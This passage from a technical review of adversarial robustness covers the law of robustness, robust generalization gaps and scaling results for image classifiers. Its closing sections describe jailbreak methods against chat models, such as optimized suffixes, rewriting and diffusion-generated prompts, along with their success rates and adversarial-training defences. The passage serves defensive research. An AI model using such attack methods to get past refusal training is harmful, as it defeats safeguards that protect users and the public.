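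$$N e^{-nd/L^2}.$$

If the functions in the class have $p$ parameters of moderate size, a finite list of $N$ functions, with $\log N$ of order $p$, covers the class closely enough. A fit is then unlikely unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

The law is close to the best possible, because a function with $n(d+1)$ parameters can fit the data smoothly. The function adds up one bump per training example, and each bump needs $d$ numbers for its centre and one for its label.

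The limit on the size of the parameters matters too. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network with enormous weights that violates the law with a single adjustable parameter. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks without any limit on the weights, up to a logarithmic factor. Each ReLU unit puts a kink in the function, and a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can change slope by at most $2L$ at a kink. A small Lipschitz constant therefore limits what each unit contributes, however large its weights are.

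The number of parameters needed also depends on the tails of the input distribution. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, extended the law to distributions with heavier tails than a Gaussian. When $p$ is much larger than $n$, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant weakens to about $n\sqrt d/p$, and Peter constructed data for which this weaker bound has the right order. For such data, a bounded Lipschitz constant may take only $n\sqrt d$ parameters, which is 2.8 million at the size of CIFAR-10. Peter also cites a result by Bombari and colleagues that random features models stay non-robust at every size, so a large parameter count is not always enough.

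### What the law predicts for images

MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is $4.7 \times 10^7$. For CIFAR-10 it is $1.5 \times 10^8$.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. They argue that $d$ should be the effective dimension of the data, not the number of pixels. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters, which roughly matches the experiments.

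Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, and the same reasoning for ImageNet shows why. They guess an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 values in an image, which gives $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. Networks trained robustly on ImageNet at the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$, so they suggest that robust ImageNet models may not have been large enough yet. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension. With 14 million images, that gives $5.6 \times 10^8$ parameters, which is within the range of those networks.

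The number of parameters needed also depends on the attack radius. A function that outputs $\pm1$ on the training images and has Lipschitz constant $L$ keeps its sign within a distance $1/L$ of each one. Guaranteeing robustness at radius $r$ this way requires $L \le 1/r$, so the law's lower bound is only about $ndr^2$ parameters. The table gives this bound for the usual $\ell_\infty$ attacks, using the root-mean-square pixel values from earlier (0.33 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10) and omitting constants and logarithms.

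| | MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| $nd$ | $4.7 \times 10^7$ | $1.5 \times 10^8$ |
| Length of the attack relative to the image, $r$ | 0.91 | 0.063 |
| $ndr^2$ | $3.9 \times 10^7$ | $6 \times 10^5$ |

By this count, MNIST needs a larger network than CIFAR-10. Yet small networks are robust on MNIST, while networks with tens of millions of weights misclassify about half of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images. A smaller effective dimension would lower the figure for MNIST, but also for CIFAR-10. The law does not explain why the gap is so much larger on CIFAR-10.

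The law also requires noisy labels. Without noise, a small smooth function might fit the data perfectly, as a linear classifier does when the classes are far apart. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating as noise the few percent of test images that good models get wrong. They point out that early stopping can avoid the law's conclusion, because the law covers only functions that fit the data better than the noise level.

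The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, since multiplying the classifier's scores by ten changes the constant but none of the decisions. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead used the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They proved that fitting noisy labels while keeping this distance large again takes about $nd$ parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances and higher test accuracy.

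### From the law to the robust generalization gap

The law relates training error to smoothness but does not cover the robust generalization gap. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the three a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this relation for the squared loss.

Let $\hat R_0(f)$ be the ordinary training error of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$. An attack of radius $\epsilon$ can change its output by at most $L\epsilon$, so the robust training error is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R_0(f)} + L\epsilon)^2$. No function can have an error below $\sigma^2$ on new data. Therefore

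$$\tilde R(f) - \tilde R_n(f) \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \Big(\sqrt{\hat R_0(f)} + L\epsilon\Big)^2.$$

A smooth function that fits noisy labels must have a gap. For example, if $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, the training error is 0.05 and $L\epsilon = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.095, compared with at least 0.15 without an attack. This guaranteed gap comes from fitting noise and shrinks as the attack radius grows, so it does not explain why the gap is wider under attack.

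More and colleagues combined this inequality with an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity of smooth functions. Their global result, for the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant $L$, is that $L$ must grow at least like $n^{1/d}$, which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10. Wu, Huang and Zhang had already found this rate for arbitrary bounded data without an attacker in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022).

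The local result covers only functions whose squared robust loss averages at most $r_0$. If such a function fits the data $\tau$ below the noise level, then

$$L \gtrsim \frac{\Delta}{\epsilon\sqrt{\sigma^2-\tau} + D n^{-1/d} + \epsilon\sqrt{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta \approx \tau - 2C_d\Big(n^{-1/d} + \sqrt{r_0/n}\Big),$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the input space and $C_d$ depends only on the dimension. For a fixed radius, this bound stops growing with $n$ and levels off at a constant divided by $\epsilon$.

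The change seems to come from the $L\epsilon$ term in the gap inequality, since keeping that term in the global argument would give the same ceiling. More and colleagues instead attribute it to looking at a smaller set of functions. The local bound is vacuous for images unless $C_d$ is below about one half, because $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996 on CIFAR-10 and $\tau$ can't exceed 1. Neither result depends on the number of parameters, so they don't determine how large a network must be.

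### Accurate on clean images, robust only on the training set

Adversarially trained networks usually do well on clean test images, which any explanation based on size has to allow for. Li and Li describe a classifier with this behaviour that needs few extra weights. Start with an accurate but non-robust classifier $f_{\text{clean}}$, and override it inside the training perturbation sets:

$$f_S(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \in B(x_i) \text{ for some training example } i,\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

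This classifier has zero robust training error and is as accurate as $f_{\text{clean}}$ on clean test images. On attacked test images it is about as bad as $f_{\text{clean}}$, because the overrides protect only the training examples.

If the number of weights in $f_{\text{clean}}$ is polynomial in $d$, the combined network needs only about $nd$ more. Li and Li also extended the exponential lower bound of Li and colleagues to this setting, so some distributions require exponentially many weights for robustness on new data. They suggest that adversarial training finds the memorizing classifier because it needs far fewer weights than one that is robust on new data.

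Real networks do not match this construction closely, because some of their robustness carries over to new images. A network that only memorized its training images would be no more robust on new images than an ordinary one, but adversarial training raised VGG-19's robust test accuracy from zero to about 41%.

Li and Li also analysed how training could lead to memorization, using artificial inputs made of patches. One patch holds a signal, $+\alpha w$ or $-\alpha w$ depending on the label, and the others hold random noise. The attacker can shrink the signal to almost nothing but can't change the noise. A two-layer convolutional network first learns the signal well enough to classify clean inputs. The attack leaves too little signal to lower the training loss, so the network then memorizes each training example's noise. New inputs have different noise, so the attack succeeds on at least about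 half of them.

Their simulation shows the same sequence. After training on 20 examples, the network correctly classified every attacked training example and 98.5% of clean test examples, but only 17.5% of attacked test examples. However, they set the attack radius equal to the length of the signal, so the attacker could erase the signal, and no classifier of any size could have beaten chance on attacked test examples.

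### Benign overfitting under attack

With a weaker attack on similar data, a network can fit the noise in every training example and still be robust on new ones, which theorists call benign overfitting. Earlier work proved that this can happen in adversarially trained linear classifiers and two-layer networks. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved the same for a simplified vision transformer in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*.

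Their inputs have $M$ patches. One holds a signal, $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$ depending on the label, and the others hold Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ per coordinate. The two signals have the same length $\|\mu\|$ and are at right angles. The attacker can move every patch by up to $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma_p\sqrt d},$$

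where $d$ is the dimension of a patch. The theorem covers two ranges of the radius, which depend on the width $d_h$ of the attention layer.

| | Small radius | Moderate radius |
|---|---|---|
| Radius $\epsilon$ | At most of order $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$ | Larger, up to a constant times $\|\mu\|$ |
| Signal condition | $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ at least a constant | $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ at least of order 1/(target training loss) |
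| Attention | Learns to favour the signal patch | Stays nearly uniform, so the network acts as a linear classifier |
| Training time | Shorter | $M$ times longer |

In both ranges the robust training loss reaches its target, which can be close to zero, and the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,\big(1-\epsilon/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big)$$

for some constant $C$. With $d = 1024$, a ratio of 0.2 and $C = 1$, the bound is about 0.004% when the radius is half the signal's length.

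Zhang and colleagues prove that once the radius reaches $\|\mu\|$, every classifier has a robust test error of at least 25%, and they describe their range of radii as almost tight. The true limit is lower, as an example with signals $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ shows. The attacker can move both to $(0.5, 0.5)$, a distance of 0.71. The classes then look identical, so every classifier is wrong at least half the time. The constant in the moderate range must therefore be below 0.71.

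The theorem assumes a very high dimension. Ignoring logarithms and other factors, $d_h$ must be at least $n^2$ and $d$ at least $n^2 d_h$, so $d$ must be at least $n^4$. That is about 234,000 for 22 examples and about $6 \times 10^{18}$ for 50,000. In such high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles to each other, so weights that memorize the noise in one example barely respond to the noise in a new one.

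The effect may not need dimensions that high. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 2 to 22 synthetic examples with $d = 1024$, and a curve of constant $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ separated the networks that were robust on new data from those that were not. They saw the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet after adding Gaussian noise to the images. When the signal was weak or there were few examples, the network still fitted the attacked training data but was not robust on new data.

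All the labels in their model are correct, whereas the law of robustness assumes noisy labels. Zhang and colleagues cite a contrasting result by Hao and Zhang (2024), in which linear regression and a related kernel model fit noisy data, develop large Lipschitz constants and become less robust. CIFAR-10 would be closer to the noisy case if Dong and colleagues are right that the one-hot labels of hard images become wrong under attack.

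## What lowers robust test error in practice?

Robust test error is robust training error plus the gap, so a training method can narrow the gap just by fitting the attacked training images less well. In the CIFAR-10 figures from Xiao and colleagues, the gap shrank from 53 points with plain adversarial training to 20 with the methods of 2020 and 2021, which added data augmentation and extra images. But robust training error rose by 20 points, so robust test error fell by only 13.

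Early stopping also narrows the gap by fitting the training images less closely. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports results for a pre-activation ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs with plain adversarial training. At the end, its robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images. Around epoch 100, where early stopping would end the run, robust training accuracy was about 60%. Early stopping had the smallest gap of the methods compared, but not the best robust test accuracy. To do better, a method has to keep the gap small while fitting more of the training images.

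Most published comparisons give only test accuracy. The main source is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust models with AutoAttack but doesn't list their training accuracies.

### Extra images with guessed labels

Apart from early stopping, the first large gains came from training on more images. In the self-training method of Carmon and colleagues, described earlier, an ordinary classifier predicts labels for a large collection of unlabelled images. A new network then trains adversarially on a weighted mix of the labelled and pseudo-labelled images. The first classifier doesn't have to be robust, because it only labels unattacked images.

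For CIFAR-10, the extra images came from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. On RobustBench, Carmon and colleagues' WRN-28-10 has 59.5% robust accuracy. The original TRADES model, trained with the same kind of loss on CIFAR-10 alone, has 53.1% with a deeper network and a slightly smaller attack radius.

### Images from a generator

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues replaced it with synthetic images in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). Using the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, they trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. They generated new images with this model, labelled them with an ordinary classifier and trained the robust network on a mixture of real and generated images.

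The table shows RobustBench results for one architecture, WRN-70-16, at a radius of 8/255. The rows also differ in other training settings, so not all of the difference comes from the images.

| Extra training images | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Real images from 80 Million Tiny Images | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 1 million generated (2021) | 88.54 | 64.20 |
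| 100 million generated (2021) | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 50 million generated by a newer diffusion model (2023) | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Generated images did as well as the real ones, and a better generator then added more than four points with half as many images.

It's odd that generated images help, since the generator was trained only on the training set. Gowal and colleagues showed that the images don't even need to look real. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images of each class and sampled 100,000 very blurry images per class. Adding these raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 0.93 points when 80% of each batch was real. Any share of real images between 50% and 90% helped, and smaller shares hurt.

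They explain this with a set of sufficient conditions. The classifier that supplies the labels must be accurate on realistic images. The generator must not produce images that fool that classifier, and it must have some chance of producing every realistic image. A network of unlimited size could then learn to be robust from enough samples. For a network of limited size, they require the generator to match the true distribution, which is why quality matters in practice. The unlimited case does little to explain the Gaussian result, because a million blurry samples almost certainly include nothing close to a real photograph.

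Good generated images also prevent robust overfitting. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares three generators on a WRN-28-10, and only the diffusion model's samples kept robust test accuracy from falling after the learning rate cut. The effect is clearer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), where Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers with 50 million generated images and kept the last checkpoint. Training three times longer, for 6,000 epochs of 50,000 images each, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.3% to 72.5%. When Rice and colleagues trained on only the original images, longer training lowered robust accuracy at every network width.

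Wu and colleagues also varied the mix of real and generated training images. A transformer trained only on real images had 56.9% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. With nine generated images for every real one, it had 73.8%, and with generated images alone it still had 73.6%.

### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the network's weights as well as its inputs. It solves

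$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\|} \; \tilde R_n(w + v),$$

where $v_l$ is the change to the weights of layer $l$. The limit is a fraction $\gamma$ of the layer's own size, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can leave its outputs unchanged. Each update has three steps:

1. Attack the batch of images with PGD, using the current weights.
2. Move the weights one step in the direction that most increases the loss on the attacked batch, within the limit.
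3. Compute the gradient at the moved weights, and apply the resulting update to the original weights.

Suppose two settings of the weights both have a robust training loss of 0.1, but changing the weights within the allowed distance can raise the loss to 0.15 from the first setting and to 0.9 from the second. Ordinary adversarial training treats the two equally, while weight perturbation strongly favors the first, which lies in a flatter region. Its objective is the ordinary robust training loss plus the rise in loss caused by the weight perturbation $v$, so unlike early stopping, it still favors a closer fit to the training data.

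On RobustBench, a WRN-34-10 trained with weight perturbation and no extra data has 56.2% robust accuracy, three points more than the TRADES model with the same architecture. The advantage is much smaller with extra images. A WRN-28-10 trained with weight perturbation has 60.0% robust accuracy, compared with 59.5% for Carmon and colleagues' network, but its standard accuracy is 1.4 points lower. Perhaps weight perturbation and extra data remove much of the same overfitting. In the ME-A experiments described earlier, however, the gains from a related method did add to those from extra data.

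The case for weight perturbation rests on a correlation. The gap widened as the loss surface sharpened during training, and the training methods with flatter surfaces had smaller gaps. But Xu and Zhang cite two 2024 studies in which flatness predicted robust generalization poorly, and note that sharper minima sometimes have smaller gaps. Weight perturbation does help, but flatness may not fully explain why.

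### Weight averaging and label smoothing

Weight averaging, which came up earlier as a special case of ME-A, updates the averaged weights $\bar\theta$ after every training step:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.995\,\bar\theta + 0.005\,\theta.$$

The average covers roughly the last few hundred steps. Gowal and colleagues put the gain at about one point, similar to the gain from their Gaussian images.

With ten classes, label smoothing of 0.1 sets the target probability to 0.91 for the given label and 0.01 for each of the others. This raised the AutoAttack accuracy of Wu and colleagues' transformer from 70.5% to 71.1%, and stronger smoothing gave no further gain. Smoothing gained about 2.5 points at the end of training in Dong and colleagues' experiments on memorized labels, which used no extra images. The gain was probably smaller for Wu and colleagues because their generated images had already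 removed most of the overfitting that smoothing would otherwise limit.

### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

All the best recipes now combine these ingredients. To study how much more data and larger networks can help, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They used seven generator settings of different quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

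They fitted the loss on attacked test images with

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images. Training takes about $7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, so for a fixed budget there is a best way to divide the compute between a larger network and more images. With good images, both should grow at about the same rate, so four times the compute pays for about twice the parameters and twice the images.

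By this rule, the record network of 2023, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their largest run, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.7% with at least six times as much compute as the smaller network.

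The fitted curve flattens out near 90% robust accuracy, which is also the estimated human level. Reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited perfect images, hundreds of millions of times the compute of the study's best network. That would occupy 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 for an estimated 3,000 years or so.

The estimate of $E$, the loss that remains with infinite parameters and data, depends partly on the choice of formula. For one good generator, one formula gives 0.56 and a second that also includes a constant gives 0.55. A plain power law, which has no constant, predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, below both estimates. All three formulas fit the training runs, so these estimates of $E$ are extrapolations over many orders of magnitude. In both fits with a constant, better images would not help much in the limit, since even perfect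 images lower the estimates only to 0.48 and 0.52.

### How often do attacks change what people see?

A ceiling on robust accuracy below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack, and on average the three got about 64% right. Assuming they would also have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.5%.

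They then called an image valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of four judges (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly. This left 727 invalid images. On 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced something that looked like another class. On the valid images alone, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and human accuracy rises to 96.5%.

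Some of the human error would remain without the attack. People were about 25 points more accurate on the unattacked versions of the same images. If that means percentage points, they still misread about 11% of the unattacked images, and the photographs themselves, which are tiny and ambiguous, account for roughly 3 of the 9.5 points of human error.

The match between the human 90% and the fitted 90% also looks partly accidental. The attacks targeted the network, not the people, so the human figure measures how well people classify one network's adversarial examples. Attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so a different network would give a different number. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares robust ImageNet classifiers with human judgments and finds that robust networks do not necessarily categorize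 images as people do.

I'd still take the invalid images seriously, because they make up about 7% of the test set, a large share of the remaining error. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that attacks during training create such images, which fits Dong and colleagues' argument that an attack can make a one-hot label wrong.

### Scaling on ImageNet

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) took the same approach to ImageNet, with models of up to a billion parameters and more than a billion images. Its framework, AdvXL, reduces computation by training first for a long time on shrunken images with a weak attack of one or two steps, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so a frozen text model turns each caption into a target for the image network.

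The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD at a radius of 4/255. Larger data sets were added to ImageNet-1K, the standard training set of 1.28 million images. The third-to-last column counts the images the network processed in the first stage, including repeats.

| Network | Training images | Images processed | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 74.8 | 54.7 |
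| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | plus ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | plus ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | plus ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | plus DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 83.3 | 68.2 |

On ImageNet-1K, the larger network raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. With ten times as many distinct images and a longer training schedule, the gain was 2.2 points. More varied images raised robust accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1% even when the amount of training stayed the same.

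Scaling without adversarial training seems to be a separate question. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times more data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%. But the attacks were random noise, masks, common corruptions and style changes. None of these searches for the worst point in a perturbation set, so the numbers can't be compared with AutoAttack results.

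### The best current results

The highest published robust accuracies appear to be 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and 71.0% on ImageNet. The table compares them with other leading models.

| Data and radius | Model | Extra training data | Standard accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 50 million generated images | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million generated images | 93.68 | 73.71 |
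| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 (Wang and colleagues) | 1.3 billion web images | 83.9 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, best without extra data in the AdvXL comparison | none | 78.9 | 59.6 |

The transformer of Wu and colleagues is not on RobustBench, where the WRN-94-16 was still first in April 2026. MeanSparse, a variant of that network with an extra operation added after training, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.3%, but ranks second because an attack designed around the extra operation lowers its score to 73.1%. The transformer and the WRN-94-16 both trained on about 500 million images, counting repeats, so the transformer's 1.3-point advantage doesn't come from longer training.

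Robust networks still make more mistakes on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% standard accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, and on ImageNet the difference is 13.1 points. Part of this difference comes from architecture. The average robust ImageNet model is 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. This comparison does not include the AdvXL network, whose standard accuracy is above the 81.5% maximum among the 30 ImageNet models compared.

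### Smaller gap or better fit?

The explanation for lower robust test error depends on the baseline. Plain adversarial training run to the end has almost no robust training error, so later methods can't have improved on it by fitting the training data better. From that baseline, robust test error on CIFAR-10 fell from about 53% to 26%, entirely because the gap between training and test error shrank.

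Most of the improvement over early stopping came from fitting the training data better. The early-stopped ResNet-18 of Rice and colleagues had 46.7% robust test error, and a similar network at about the same point in training had roughly 40% training error, a gap of about 7 points. The WRN-94-16 has 26.3% test error. If its training error is no higher than that, it fits its training images at least 14 points better than the early-stopped network did. Better fitting then accounts for at least 14 of the 20 points by which test error fell, and a smaller gap accounts for at most 7. These numbers are rough because the networks and attacks differ.

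The usual split between training error and generalization gap does not make sense for the scaling runs. The network saw nearly every generated image only once, so it had no chance to memorize them, and its loss on each new batch estimated its loss on new images from the same generator. The remaining error comes from failing to fit the generator's images and from the differences between those images and real ones. The record run is less clear-cut because one image in eight was a real CIFAR-10 photograph, and the network saw each of those about 1,250 times and could have memorized them.

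We can't make such a split for ImageNet because the AdvXL comparison includes only test accuracies. The larger network's gain is tiny on ImageNet-1K and much bigger on ImageNet-21K. This would fit a generalization gap limiting accuracy on the smaller data set and a lack of capacity limiting it on the larger one. Checking this would require only the robust training accuracy of the same six networks.

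## Does the gap appear in language models trained against adversarial prompts?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can often get an answer by rewording the request or adding text to it. Researchers call such prompts jailbreaks. Adversarial training is a common defence here too. Most studies again report only test results, but a few give enough detail to estimate a gap.

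### Requests, refusals and the attacker's options

A training example for text has three parts: a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $y^h$ that the model should not give, and a refusal $y^r$ that it should. In the setup that Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) use in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, the attacker appends a suffix $s$ of $m$ tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

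$$\max_{s \in V^m} \; \log p_\theta(y^h \mid x \oplus s).$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary and $\oplus$ joins two texts. Training then raises the probability of the refusal on the attacked request, and a second loss on ordinary instructions keeps the model useful.

With a 30,000-token vocabulary, there are more than $10^{89}$ suffixes of length 20. The search is slow, and adversarial training at that length took Fu and colleagues 12 to 14 hours for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Continuous adversarial training avoids the search by perturbing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, so PGD works as it does on images. Fu and Wang (2026) report in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* that this took 13 to 16 minutes for models of that size. Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's deeper activations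 instead.

The robust loss measures the worst response that the attacker can get. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, set $h(x,y)$ to 1 if the response $y$ helps with the harmful request $x$ and to 0 otherwise. If $A(x)$ is the set of prompts the attacker can build from $x$, the robust risk is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\tilde x \in A(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x)}\, h(x,y)\Big].$$

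Benchmarks usually report an attack success rate, often the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. This rate depends on the number of attempts, because the model samples its words at random. If a harmful answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once is 23% in 256 attempts and 63% in 1,000.

Text also differs from images because refusing is a correct response to every harmful request. A model that refuses everything has no robust error on training requests or new ones, so it has no gap. Akhondzadeh and colleagues came close to such a model by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on refusals for three rounds. It resisted all 227,944 attack attempts on its training requests, and the attacks succeeded on only 2% of new requests. But it answered only 3.6% of 250 harmless prompts, so a small gap means little unless we also know the error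 on harmless requests.

### New requests, new attacks and new wordings

Studies of language models use "generalization" for three different tests.

A test on **new requests** uses the same attack as in training but changes what the attacker asks for. Only this test measures the gap as defined for images, and only if the training and test requests come from the same distribution.

A test with **new attacks** uses the same requests but a different perturbation set, like testing an image classifier against $\ell_2$ attacks after training it against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The model can fail this test even on its training requests, so collecting more requests may not help.

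A test with **new wordings** rephrases a request, for example in the past tense or another language. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that models can be vulnerable to such simple changes even after adversarial training. If the training set holds only English requests in the present tense, it is not a random sample of what users will type. Failures on other wordings then involve a distribution shift, which the theorems on the gap do not cover.

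Many published tests change several of these at once. For example, continuous adversarial training perturbs embeddings, but its tests use new requests and attacks on tokens.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have focused on finding the worst perturbation of each prompt and neglected the choice of prompts. Adversarial training minimizes the average robust loss over a small, fixed set of prompts, and they consider this average a bad approximation of the population risk. They argue that natural language is too varied for a small set to cover and, citing Schmidt and colleagues, that robust learning needs many examples.

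Their remedy, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), resembles the use of generated images. DAT relies on a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing words anywhere in a text and can therefore start from a harmful answer and write prompts that might have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were defending. They then ran continuous adversarial training on these 1,600 prompts, with a penalty for changing the model's responses to ordinary prompts.

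They tested the result on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, using five attacks. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The last column counts a request as broken if any attack succeeded. MixAT is an earlier method that trains against both token and embedding attacks.

| Model and defence | Optimized suffix | Rewriting by another model | Random alterations | Repeated sampling | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
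|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, continuous | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 |

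DAT's advantage over MixAT comes almost entirely from the diffusion prompts, and it does no better than MixAT against the other four attacks. DAT trains on prompts made in the same way as the diffusion prompts, so that column tests it only on new requests, while the other defences face an attack they didn't train on. None of the five attacks translates the request or puts it in the past tense, so the table doesn't show whether DAT fixes the failures that motivated it.

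The ablations on Llama-3-8B are stronger evidence for the argument about coverage. Raising the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts gave a success rate of 61%, worse than training on a single effective one, so the volume of data alone does not explain the improvement. Training on the generated prompts without perturbing their embeddings left the model vulnerable to random alterations, which succeeded on 88% of requests.

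Hu and colleagues also prove that the population risk and the risk on the diffusion model's prompts differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ bounds the loss. For each harmful answer, they take the total variation distance between the real prompts behind it and the generated ones, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event, and $\varepsilon$ is the average of these distances. Small differences per word add up over a whole prompt, so $\varepsilon$ is probably close to 1, where the bound allows any difference. The theorem also assumes that the harmful answers come from the true distribution, but in practice DAT generates new prompts for 100 fixed answers. The theorem does not cover the error from having so few answers, which is the part closest to the gap in images.

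Other researchers keep the fixed set and change how they use it. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) give more weight to examples with a high loss. With their reweighting strength set to 1, two examples with losses of 0 and 2 get 12% and 88% of the weight. For one training method on Mistral-7B, reweighting lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 44% to 21%, measured on 40 requests. Reweighting can't supply requests that are missing from the set. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies a different problem, that perturbations always aimed at a fixed harmful answer produce failures that are too alike.

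### Training requests against new requests

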